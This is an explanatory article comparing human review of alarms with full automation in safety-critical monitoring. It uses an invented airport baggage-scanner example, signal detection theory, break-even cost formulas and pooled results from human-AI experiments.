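# Human review or full automation in safety-critical monitoring: which makes fewer consequential errors

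## What is compared, and which errors count

Safety-critical monitoring means watching for rare events that can kill or injure people, such as a gun in a crowd, a bomb in a suitcase, a failing heart on a hospital ward, or a pedestrian in front of a lorry. People once did all of this themselves, but cameras, scanners, bedside monitors and collision sensors now raise many of the alarms. Operators must decide whether a person should check each alarm before it triggers a response. That person can catch the machine's mistakes, but can also make new ones and delay the response. Whether the check helps depends largely on exactly what the person does and which mistakes are counted.

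### One detector, five arrangements

At an airport checkpoint, for example, software scores each X-ray image of a bag for how likely it is to show a weapon, and raises an alarm above a certain score. The decision is whether to pull the bag, and perhaps its owner, out of the queue. The airport can use this software in five ways, the first of which is to leave it switched off.

| Arrangement | Who looks at the images | What pulls a bag out |
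|---|---|---|
| Person alone | An officer, at all of them | The officer's decision |
| Machine advises, person decides | An officer, at all of them, with the software's suspicions marked | The officer's decision |
| Alarm-only review | An officer, but only at images with an alarm | An alarm that the officer confirms |
| Machine acts, person may stop it | An officer watches the system at work | The alarm, unless the officer cancels it |
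| Machine acts alone | Nobody | The alarm |

A person is usually said to be *in the loop* if they must approve the system's output before it leads to action, and *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can stop it. A system is *fully automated* if no person stands between detection and action in the individual case. The distinction is older than these terms. *Human Factors in Automation Design*, a handbook chapter by Lee and Seppelt, describes it as "management by consent" against "management by exception".

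"In the loop" covers two different jobs, though. Lee and Seppelt also separate automation that highlights from automation that filters. Highlighting leaves all the data in view and lets people direct their own attention, while filtering makes them attend to whatever the automation treats as relevant. At the checkpoint, highlighting corresponds to advice and filtering to alarm-only review. If the software overlooks a pistol, an officer who sees every image still has a chance to spot it, but one who sees only the alarms does not. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of this vocabulary, argues that putting a human in, on or next to "the loop" tells a reader little about who controls what, and repeats an older point from the automation literature that monitoring and control can be automated independently.

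Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide the work more finely, into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so "fully automated" usually describes one step, not the whole process. An airport might truthfully advertise fully automated detection while an officer opens every suspicious bag by hand. Alarm-only review fully automates the clearing of bags that raise no alarm, even though it sounds like thorough human control because a person approves every stop.

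A study's label is a poor guide to what the study tested, so studies are better classified by who saw the case and who or what triggered the action.

When a machine acts and a person may stop it, we also need to check whether the person really could. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work. The overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise the risk, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk), and want to do the job properly. Someone who meets all four can still have too little time to act. Lee and Seppelt note that some automation works on a scale of milliseconds to seconds, faster than an operator can monitor it and still respond. A baggage belt that waits ten seconds before diverting a bag leaves time for a veto, but an emergency brake that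 fires in a fraction of a second does not. A comparison that classes the driver of a car with such a brake as "on the loop" has in effect measured a machine acting alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight written partly in response to the European Union's legal requirement for it, similarly warns that bad design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do it.

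### A million bags

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the checkpoint handles 1,000,000 bags, and 100 of them contain a weapon. The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are real threats, is 0.01%. For now, the software acts alone.

Its *sensitivity*, the share of real threats that it detects, is 95%, so it raises an alarm on 95 of the 100 weapons. The other 5 get through and are *misses*, which are real threats that no person or machine acts on. Its false alarm rate is 1%, so the 999,900 harmless bags produce 9,999 *false alarms*, which are alarms where there is no threat.

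That makes 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real. The share of alarms that are real threats is the *positive predictive value*:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

About one in 106 alarms at this checkpoint leads to a weapon. The detector is reasonably accurate, but there are 9,999 harmless bags for every dangerous one, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless bags produces far more false alarms than correct ones. On a test set where one bag in ten holds a weapon, the same software's positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) would be 91%.

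Axelsson (1999) analyzed this problem for systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. He concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor and must fall to about 1 in 100,000, which he thought might be unattainable. At the checkpoint, that rate would produce 10 false alarms alongside the 95 true ones, so about 90% of alarms would be real.

Some real alarm systems resemble the invented one. Short-term conflict alerts warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 such alerts from a West African control system over eleven months. Experts judged 313 of them false, leaving 2 real ones (0.6%). The share of false alerts can be much lower. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens,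 Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 conflict alerts and found 47% of them false.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is a misleading measure when weapons are rare. The software gets 95 weapons and 989,901 harmless bags right, which is 99.0%. If the alarm were disconnected, accuracy would rise to 99.99%, because the checkpoint would make only 100 mistakes in a million, but every mistake would be a gun or bomb let onto an aircraft. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that a model can be 99% accurate on a rare event and detect no real case. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) lists using accuracy in such conditions as a common pitfall and recommends an expected cost instead, which gives more weight to errors on the rare class.

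### Ability and readiness

The 95% and the 1% depend on where the airport sets the software's alarm threshold. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have applied since the early 1960s to people watching for rare signals, separates this setting from the underlying ability to tell signals from noise.

Imagine plotting the software's scores for all the bags. Harmless bags form one bell curve, bags with weapons form another further to the right, and the two overlap. The measure *d′* (d-prime) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The *criterion* is the point on the scale above which an alarm sounds. If both curves have the same width,

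$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the checkpoint this is 1.64 + 2.33, or about 3.97. A better scanner would push the curves apart and raise d′. Moving the threshold leaves d′ where it is and only trades one kind of error for the other:

| False alarm rate | Weapons missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
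|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

All three rows describe the same detector. A study that reported only missed weapons would rank the bottom row as by far the best, even though the only difference is that the alarm goes off more easily.

People also have a d′ and a criterion. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives the machine and the person separate values for both, and the person's criterion shifts depending on whether the machine has raised an alarm. How many of the 10,094 alarms a reviewer would sort correctly depends on the reviewer's d′. A single number can mislead about people just as it can about software. *Beyond detection rate* argues that most laboratory studies of watchkeeping rely on a single measure, such as the detection rate, and so cannot distinguish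 weaker ability from greater reluctance to respond.

### Which errors are consequential

For safety, some misses matter more than others, and so do some false alarms, but all errors of each type have so far counted equally. A *consequential error* is one that harms someone or lets harm happen, not one that somebody corrects before action is taken.

The harm from each of the 9,999 false alarms depends on what happens next. If an officer glances at the screen and waves the bag on, the passenger never knows. If the belt diverts the bag, the false alarm becomes a *false action*, but a mild one, with a three-minute search and an apology. If armed police surround the passenger, the same software error becomes grave, and if somebody fires, it can't be undone. The detector's error rates don't measure how severe or reversible these outcomes are.

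Misses also vary in seriousness. Missing a forgotten penknife matters less than missing a bomb. When an alarm is correct but the response comes too late, the error fits neither column of the table. If an officer confirms an alarm after the aircraft has left, the system logs a detection, but for the people on board it is a miss. Gaube and colleagues include outcomes in their definition of oversight, judging its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Their worked example is software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The risks they list are missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary medical interventions. A radiologist's correction to the report helps only if it arrives in time for the treatment.

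Researchers can measure delay directly. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. Each additional 128 alarms an hour was associated with one more second to confirm a high-severity alarm. For low-severity alarms, fewer than 5 additional alarms an hour were associated with the same increase. The two busier departments already had an alarm about every 30 seconds, so roughly doubling the load there would delay confirmation of a high-severity alarm by about a second, if the association holds that far. Confirming an alarm is only a proxy for treating the patient, and the study compares busy hours with quiet ones rather than monitoring with and without a human check.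 Still, it gives an idea of how long the delays are. An 11-second delay matters little for a suitcase on a belt but rules out human approval when a car is about to hit something.

Which arrangement makes fewer errors depends on the measure. A highly sensitive system with no reviewer may do best on misses, because nobody can dismiss a true alarm. Human review has the advantage on false actions if the reviewer rejects most of the false alarms. Full automation will nearly always have the shorter delay, because approval takes time.

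The obvious way out is to put everything on one scale. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, a paper on comparing classifiers, gives the sort of formula that most work of this kind uses. In terms of counts it comes to:

$$\text{Cost} = (\text{false alarms acted on}) \times c_{\text{false}} + (\text{misses}) \times c_{\text{miss}}$$

Apply it to the three thresholds, with the machine acting on every alarm. If a missed weapon is 100 times as bad as a needless search, the strict setting with its 19 misses is the cheapest. It stays the cheapest until a miss is about 640 times as bad. From there up to about 10,000 times the middle setting wins, and beyond that the one that pulls out 50,000 bags. Nothing in the data can supply that ratio. It is a judgement about how many innocent people one is willing to stop in order to catch one who isn't, and it moves with the action: if a false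 alarm means drawn guns and not a rummage through a suitcase, each one costs far more and the strict setting looks better again. The same arithmetic applies when the comparison is between a reviewer and no reviewer. Two studies could agree on every count and still disagree about which arrangement is safer. (The formula also has no term for delay, so a late response has to go in as a miss or get a price of its own.)

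### What happens to the person

People don't quite behave like a second detector with a stable d′, although all of this treats them as one. Three effects recur in the research on monitoring.

*Automation bias* means following a machine's wrong output, called a commission error, or failing to act because the machine gave no alarm, called an omission error. Lee and Seppelt trace both to a diffusion of responsibility like the one in groups, where people put in less effort because others share the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that users may regard the system's judgement as better than their own, and that a preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of the bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experimental literature, finds that the bias depends partly on where people direct their attention, affects both experts and novices,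 and does not go away with training or instructions. *Deciding with the machine*, an essay on nursing, illustrates the omission error with a hypothetical new nurse who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system had flagged nothing. At the checkpoint, an officer can make an omission error only while looking at bags without alarms. Alarm-only review prevents this error only because officers no longer look at those bags.

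The *cry-wolf effect* is the habit of ignoring true alarms after many false ones. With about 105 false alarms for each true one, an officer who dismisses every alarm unseen will be right 99% of the time, which reinforces the habit. In hospitals, the problem is called alarm fatigue. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* describes its most dangerous form as conditioned inattention rather than deliberate dismissal. After thousands of alarms that needed no action, a nurse comes to assume that the next one won't either. The effect doesn't always occur. Among the controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied, a higher rate of false alerts at a facility was not associated with slower or fewer responses to true ones. The controllers often acted before the alert sounded, so they evidently had their own view of the traffic. An officer who sees only flagged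 images has no comparable source of information.

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a watch for rare events goes on. In 1948 the psychologist N. H. Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand for occasional irregular movements, and their detections dropped within a long session. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research since then, report that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or abolished the drop, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) confirm in *Advances in vigilance research* that the cause is still disputed. On one account, d′ falls, so the tired officer is worse at telling a pistol from a hairdryer. On another, the criterion moves, so the officer can still tell them apart but wants more evidence before calling a search. Experiments published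 in 1963 gave evidence for both accounts. Klein and Feltmate give weight to a third possibility, that for stretches of the watch the person isn't looking at all. Someone who isn't looking produces fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which in the data is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a lower d′.

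## When models predict that a human check reduces errors

If the officer at the checkpoint did behave like a second detector with fixed error rates, we could calculate the value of the check.

The airport switches to alarm-only review. The software raises the same 10,094 alarms, but an officer looks at each flagged image before anyone pulls a bag out. The officer rejects 95% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the true ones.

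| | Machine acts alone | Officer confirms each alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False actions | 9,999 | 500 |
| Misses | 5 | 14.5 |

Per million passengers, the check spares about 9,500 people a needless search and lets through 9.5 more weapons on average. The officer never sees the 5 weapons that the software missed, so reviewing only alarms can reduce false actions but can't reduce misses and may increase them.

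### The break-even rule

Whether that trade is a good one depends on how much worse a miss is than a false action. Write *p* for the base rate, *s* for the software's sensitivity and *f* for its false alarm rate. Let *r*<sub>F</sub> be the share of false alarms that the reviewer rejects and *r*<sub>T</sub> the share of true alarms that the reviewer dismisses. For each bag that passes through, review avoids (1 − *p*)·*f*·*r*<sub>F</sub> false actions on average and adds *p*·*s*·*r*<sub>T</sub> misses. It therefore lowers the total cost only if

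$$\frac{c_{\text{miss}}}{c_{\text{false}}} < \frac{(1-p)\, f\, r_F}{p\, s\, r_T}$$

For the checkpoint, the right-hand side is (0.9999 × 0.01 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.10), or about 1,000. The airport should have the officer if letting a weapon through is less than 1,000 times as bad as a needless search, and let the machine act alone if it is worse than that.

The fraction is easier to read as the product of two numbers. The first is the number of false alarms for each true one, 105, which depends on the software and on how rare weapons are. The second depends on the officer, who is 9.5 times as likely to reject a false alarm as a true one (0.95 / 0.10). If the officer dismissed alarms without looking, the second number would be 1 and the break-even point would drop to 105.

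The break-even point depends heavily on how rare weapons are. With the same software and the same officer, it falls from 1,000 to 0.9 on a test set where one bag in ten holds a weapon. Review would then be worthwhile only if missing a weapon were slightly less bad than searching a harmless bag. A laboratory that fills its test set with weapons to save time can therefore make a human check look pointless even if it would be sensible at a real checkpoint.

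The officer's instructions also affect the result. This officer's d′ on flagged bags is about 2.9. If the same officer, with the same d′, is told to clear a bag only when nearly certain it is safe, and so dismisses 1% of true alarms instead of 10%, they will dismiss about 73% of the false ones. Misses then come to about 6 and false actions to about 2,740, and the break-even point rises to about 7,600.

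### A second look at every bag

In a different arrangement the officer sees all million images and judges them without knowing what the software made of them. Security staff pull a bag out if either the officer or the software signals. Nobody approves the machine's alarms any more, and the officer is simply a second source of them. Say that this officer spots 80% of weapons and wrongly flags 2% of harmless bags. If the two make their errors independently,

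$$\text{misses} = 100 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 1$$

$$\text{false actions} = 999{,}900 \times (1 - 0.99 \times 0.98) \approx 29{,}800$$

Compared with the machine alone, the checkpoint catches 4 more weapons and searches about 19,800 more harmless bags, or roughly 4,950 per extra weapon. The software could get down to 1 miss by itself only at its most sensitive setting, with 49,995 false alarms. Adding the officer gets misses down to 1 with fewer false alarms.

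That conclusion depends on the assumption that the officer and the software err independently. A pistol lying edge-on behind a laptop is hard for the software to detect, and probably for the officer as well. Suppose the officer overlooks 60% of the weapons that the software missed, rather than 20%. Misses then rise to 3, while false actions stay at 29,800. The officer's overall sensitivity can remain at 80%, so testing the officer alone would not reveal the problem. With a slightly lower threshold, the software alone could also get down to 3 misses, with about 18,300 false alarms. The airport would do better to lower the threshold and drop the officer's check. This holds even if the officer wrongly flags every harmless bag that the software does, the most favourable overlap possible, because false actions then fall only to about 20,000.

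Shared errors are also a problem in alarm-only review, where they involve false alarms. The only harmless bags the officer sees are those the machine mistook for weapons. If the hairdryers that look like pistols to the machine also look like pistols to people, the officer will reject far fewer than 95% of these false alarms, however good the officer is with ordinary luggage. Using the break-even rule therefore requires measuring *r*<sub>F</sub> on the machine's own false alarms.

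### The price of delay

So far the officer has had all the time in the world. Let *L* be the share of threats that are complete before the review ends but that the machine, acting at once, would have stopped. With *N* cases, the hits under review are

$$\text{hits} = N\, p\, s\, (1-r_T)(1-L)$$

When *L* is 20%, hits fall from 85.5 to about 68, and misses rise to about 32. In the break-even rule, *r*<sub>T</sub> becomes *r*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>T</sub>)·*L*, because a true alarm confirmed too late is no more useful than one dismissed. This raises the share of true alarms lost from 10% to 28% and lowers the break-even point from 1,000 to about 360.

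*L* depends on how long the review takes relative to the time available. If the time available varies exponentially around a mean τ, a review that takes *t* comes too late for a share 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup> of the threats. A 13-second check comes too late for about 20% of them when the mean is one minute, and about 2% when it is ten minutes. For automatic emergency braking, *L* is close to 1.

Alarms also queue for review. At ten seconds each, 10,094 alarms take 28 hours to review, and if they arrive in bunches, the last in each bunch isn't reviewed until the others are done. A more sensitive setting produces more alarms and so lengthens the delay too, but the formula leaves this out because it treats *L* as a constant.

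### Setting the alarm for the pair

The formal study of such arrangements goes back to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985), which considers operators in automated factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms. An automatic monitor alerts the operator, who may then examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act. Sorkin and Woods modelled the monitor and the operator as two detectors watching noisy, partially correlated channels.

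Their main result concerns the machine's threshold. Designers usually set it where the machine's own hits and false alarms are best balanced. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best performance for the machine and the person together, and that the performance of the pair depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the person's way of monitoring. The checkpoint shows why. Here are the software's three settings, each with and without the officer who rejects 95% of false alarms and dismisses 10% of true ones:

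| Software's false alarm rate | No review: misses | No review: false actions | With review: misses | With review: false actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 27 | 50 |
| 1% | 5 | 9,999 | 14.5 | 500 |
| 5% | 1 | 49,995 | 10.9 | 2,500 |

Without a reviewer, moving from the 1% setting to the 5% setting adds about 10,000 searches for each extra weapon found. With a reviewer, it adds about 560, because the officer dismisses most of the new false alarms. A machine paired with an officer should therefore use a more sensitive setting than a machine alone. The break-even point of 1,000 also slightly understated the value of review. If a miss is exactly as bad as 1,000 searches, review and no review tie at the 1% setting, but review at the 5% setting beats both.

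The table is based on the assumption that the officer judges the last alarm as carefully as the first, but at the 5% setting there are about 50,000 alarms, which would take 139 hours to check at ten seconds each. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended choosing the machine's settings to suit the operator's workload, and they expected large gains from doing so. They also warned that the operator and machine together may be able to achieve only a narrow range of detection and error rates.

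### How much a person can add to a good machine

An officer who knows whether the software has raised an alarm can do better than either rule above by being more willing to call a search when there is an alarm and more reluctant when there isn't. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the largest possible gain from doing this. They call the arrangement a tandem because the person decides last, using both their own observation and the machine's output. Earlier theory had shown that a tandem whose members use their information optimally is never worse than a parallel arrangement, where each decides separately and a fixed rule combines the answers.

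The optimal behaviour follows from Bayes' theorem. An alarm from the checkpoint software multiplies the odds of a weapon by 95 (sensitivity over false alarm rate), and the absence of an alarm divides them by about 20. So the officer should demand 95 times less evidence from a flagged bag than without the software, and 20 times more from an unflagged one. For an officer with a d′ of 2.9, the criteria for flagged and unflagged bags should lie about 2.6 standard deviations apart, a very large gap. On the evidence scale, the optimal distance between the criteria depends only on the quality of the aid, not on the officer's ability or the cost of errors.

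Meyer and Kuchar then varied the machine's threshold, let the person respond optimally, and recorded the best combined d′:

| Person's d′ | Machine's d′ | Best possible d′ together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 |

Two equal detectors help each other noticeably. A person half as good as the machine adds almost nothing, even with perfect use of the information. Part of the loss comes from the machine answering only yes or no. If it passed on its full score, two detectors with a d′ of 1 could reach 1.41. The following approximation accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values:

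$$d'_{\text{together}} \approx \sqrt{d'^{\,2}_{\text{person}} + d'^{\,2}_{\text{machine}} - 0.3\, d'_{\text{person}}\, d'_{\text{machine}}}$$

With values of 2.9 for the officer and 3.97 for the software at the checkpoint, the model predicts about 4.55, if it still holds for values that high. On the same scale, alarm-only review gives 4.35. Acting if either party signals gives 4.21 with independent errors and 3.77 with the shared blind spots, which is lower than the software's 3.97 alone.

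Raising d′ from 3.97 to 4.55 makes a large difference when nearly a million bags are harmless. A single detector with a d′ of 4.55 could hold the misses at 5 and raise about 1,800 false alarms, where the software raises 9,999. The human check is nearly worthless in the table's bottom row, where the machine is twice as good as the person, and each improvement in detectors moves more jobs towards that case.

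These figures are upper limits because Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the machine have uncorrelated information about the case. They say the real benefit is probably smaller, since the two often use the same information. They also modelled people who trust the machine too much or too little, by making the gap between the two criteria wider or narrower than it should be. Someone who ignores the machine performs like a person alone, and someone who trusts it absolutely performs like the machine alone. When the person and the machine are equally good, neither mistake reduces performance much. If the machine is three times as good as the person, a person who underrates it makes the combined result worse than the machine's alone. If the machine is half as good, a person who overrates it does worse than they would alone.

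Douer and Meyer approached the person's contribution from another side. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* they measure how much of the uncertainty about the final action remains once the machine's output is known:

$$\text{Responsibility} = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here *X* is the person's action, *Y* is the machine's output, and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 0 if the machine's output determines the person's action and 1 if the person acts without regard to it. The officer who confirms alarms scores about 0.45. The value measures influence rather than benefit, so an officer who tossed a coin over every alarm would still score about 0.22. The paper concludes that the human share is often low even where the person formally has major functions, and that a general policy of keeping humans in the loop is therefore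 a misleading guide to design.

### When the signal is the machine's mistake

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to an overseer who looks for wrong or unfair outputs, so the "signal" is a machine error rather than a gun in a bag. Features of the task, the system and the person can change the overseer's sensitivity to these errors or readiness to report them. The theory is straightforward to apply to inaccurate outputs, but for unfair ones somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, since otherwise there is no fact about which outputs are errors.

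The two oversight jobs at the checkpoint differ in how often the reviewer meets an error. Of the 10,094 alarms, 99% are errors, so an officer who reviews them finds mistakes constantly. Of the roughly 990,000 bags that the software clears, 5 are errors, or one in 198,000. A person who audits the cleared bags may work for years without meeting an error, and better software makes these errors even rarer.

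### Why a reliable aid often ends in worse decisions

*Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, describes a pattern in which people do better with a good aid than without one, but worse than the aid would have done alone. The article calls this *verschlimmbessern*, a German word meaning to make something worse by trying to improve it. It cites a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey for the pattern, *Why Highly Reliable Decision Support Systems Often Lead to Suboptimal Performance*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems*.

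It gives three reasons. People who are responsible want to contribute something, and agreeing with a machine all day doesn't feel like a contribution. They underestimate how accurate the machine is, even after seeing the figures. And they dismiss advice from a machine that they would accept from a colleague. All three would keep the officer's two criteria too close together, which is undertrust in Meyer and Kuchar's model.

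Laboratory results mostly agree. Psychologists call the tendency to adjust one's criterion too little "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar trace it through decades of experiments. In a 1974 experiment by J. D. Ingleby, people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. When the cue appeared, they shifted their criterion less than they should have, unless the cue was very accurate. In that case they seemed to stop listening closely, although the sound was still the better source of information. In simulated production tasks, people gave a worthless aid too much weight by continuing to respond to a warning light that had no connection with the state of the system.

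Later experiments point the same way:

- Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, ran two classification experiments. The participants' behaviour largely matched the theory, except that those with poor ability relied too little on a system much better than they were.
- Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a financial fraud task and told them that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, or told them nothing. Only those who knew it to be 100% reliable followed it systematically. The others scored below the aid's own reliability.
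- *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared 127 people with an optimal user of the same aid. They fell short consistently, and they used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful.

These tasks were simple, and the participants had little information besides the stimulus and the aid. A real officer may know something that the software doesn't, such as what the passenger said about the bag. That is the strongest argument for keeping a person, and a reason to measure how much the person knows independently of the software before deciding. The In-Mind article rejects removing people altogether, partly on ethical grounds and partly because the pair might outperform the machine. The ethical argument has to be judged separately. The performance argument is weak where the machine is far better and both look at the same image, because Meyer and Kuchar's ceiling then leaves the pair very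 little room to improve on the machine.

Two of the article's remedies fit the models well. One is for the machine to report its confidence as low, medium or high, which recovers some of the information lost in a yes-or-no alarm. The other is to have a person check only the uncertain cases. At the checkpoint, the belt could automatically divert any bag that scores above the strict threshold, and the officer could check only the weaker alarms. The strict threshold catches 81 weapons and stops 1,000 harmless bags. The officer then confirms about 12.5 of the other 14 true alarms and about 450 of the other 8,999 false ones. The total is 6.4 misses and 1,450 false actions, which is better than letting the machine act on every alarm unless a miss is worse than about 6,100 false actions. This calculation assumes that the officer is as good with faint weapons as with obvious ones, which is optimistic.

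### Where the assumptions fail

**Fixed thresholds.** The break-even rule assumes that *r*<sub>F</sub> and *r*<sub>T</sub> stay constant when the airport changes its software, threshold or staffing. But *r*<sub>T</sub> may rise with the number of false alarms because of the cry-wolf effect. Both rates may also depend on the time available, and Rieger and Manzey (2020) tested whether people rely more on an aid under time pressure. Meyer and Kuchar also assume that the person's costs are the same as the system's. An officer who would lose their job over a missed bomb, but face no consequences for a needless search, has good reason to confirm nearly every alarm.

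Most of these models assume that attention is constant, so d′ is the same for every case. Meyer and Kuchar recount an experiment by Papastavrou and Lehto in which the pair did better than either the person or the alarm alone. Its data suggested that people may operate on two different performance curves, perhaps because they look more carefully when an alarm is present. That would help when officers review only alarms, but it would make them less reliable at catching what the software missed. Checking alarms can also draw attention away from other tasks. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, tracked people's eyes in a flight simulation with several tasks and alarms between about 69% and 94% reliable, on the premise that operators must redistribute their attention to make up for alarms they can't fully trust. A model with one detector and one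 task doesn't account for what the operator stops watching meanwhile. It also doesn't include the benefit of an aid that makes the work easier, which Meyer and Kuchar say they leave out.

**Independence.** Besides sharing blind spots with people, machines can make errors that depend on one another from one case to the next. A dirty lens or a new kind of packaging can produce a run of false alarms, so few days may match the yearly average false alarm rate. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such runs in a different kind of machine, AI agents that write software and carry out other multi-step tasks. Knowing an agent's recent errors improved predictions of its later ones, in one data set of 78 test sessions with 52 errors and in another with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. They call the analysis exploratory, and an agent can build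 on its own mistakes in a way that a baggage scanner can't. But if a detector's errors do cluster, the best amount of human checking changes from hour to hour and is highest just after errors begin. Yan and colleagues' model assumes that the supervisor notices each error promptly, and they point out that with a delay, errors can pile up before anyone takes over.

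## Pooled results from experiments comparing people, AI and both

Models can predict how much a person could add to a machine's performance, but experiments are needed to measure how much people actually add. The most useful kind is a *three-arm comparison*, which tests people alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same cases. Without the machine-alone arm, an experiment can't show whether human review results in fewer errors than full automation.

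Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Many experiments had several conditions, so the pool contains 370 results. The tasks were varied and included sorting images, predicting house prices and writing code.

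### Beating people alone and beating the better of the two

A person and an AI working together can outperform people working alone or, which is harder, whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues made both comparisons using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. This allows results in different units to be averaged together. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.5 would mean a difference of 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

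On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). A company may therefore be right that its software makes guards more accurate without having shown that guards using the software are more accurate than the software alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues point out that the comparison with people alone is still useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If full automation is an option, we also need to compare the combination with the AI alone. The supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, has those figures:

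| Combination compared with | All 370 results | AI better alone (249) | People better alone (121) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |

(Each row comes from its own statistical model, so figures that ought to match, such as −0.53 and −0.54, differ slightly.)

Adding a person to the AI improved performance by 0.30 on average, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62, so the true average could be zero. The average also depends on which tasks researchers studied.

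The pooled result combines large gains on tasks that people did better with losses on tasks that the AI did better. An airport deciding whether to keep its officer needs to know whether the officer or the AI does the task better, and so which of the two right-hand columns applies.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from one experiment. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online and gave each of them 30 items to classify. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer, and some also saw notes on the kinds of item that the AI often got wrong. On two of the tasks the AI was equally accurate:

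| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the reviews, people using the AI were 14 percentage points more accurate than people alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task overall are also better at deciding when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves.

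By a rough estimate, when only one of the participant and the AI would have been right alone, participants chose the right answer about 60% of the time for the hotel reviews and about 86% of the time for the birds. In those same cases, always siding with the AI would have been right 69% of the time for the hotel reviews, and participants who always trusted themselves would have been right 61% of the time for the birds. The estimate assumes that people and the AI make their errors independently, and that the pair is never right when both would have been wrong alone. Under these assumptions, exactly one is right in about 48% of cases for the hotel reviews, where the pair's overall accuracy was 69%, and in about 36% for the birds.

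The ceiling that Meyer and Kuchar calculated explains why a weak partner adds little. It can't account for the loss on the reviews, because an ideal user of an aid never does worse than the better party alone.

Another possible explanation is that people can spot a wrong bird name more easily than a wrong verdict on a review. Cabrera and colleagues found that the effect of their notes depended on how obvious the AI's failures were to people and on whether people could correct an answer they knew was wrong. If the same two factors determine whether a person improves on the AI, overall accuracy is only a rough sign of them. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI on average could then still be useful if the AI's mistakes are obvious to a person.

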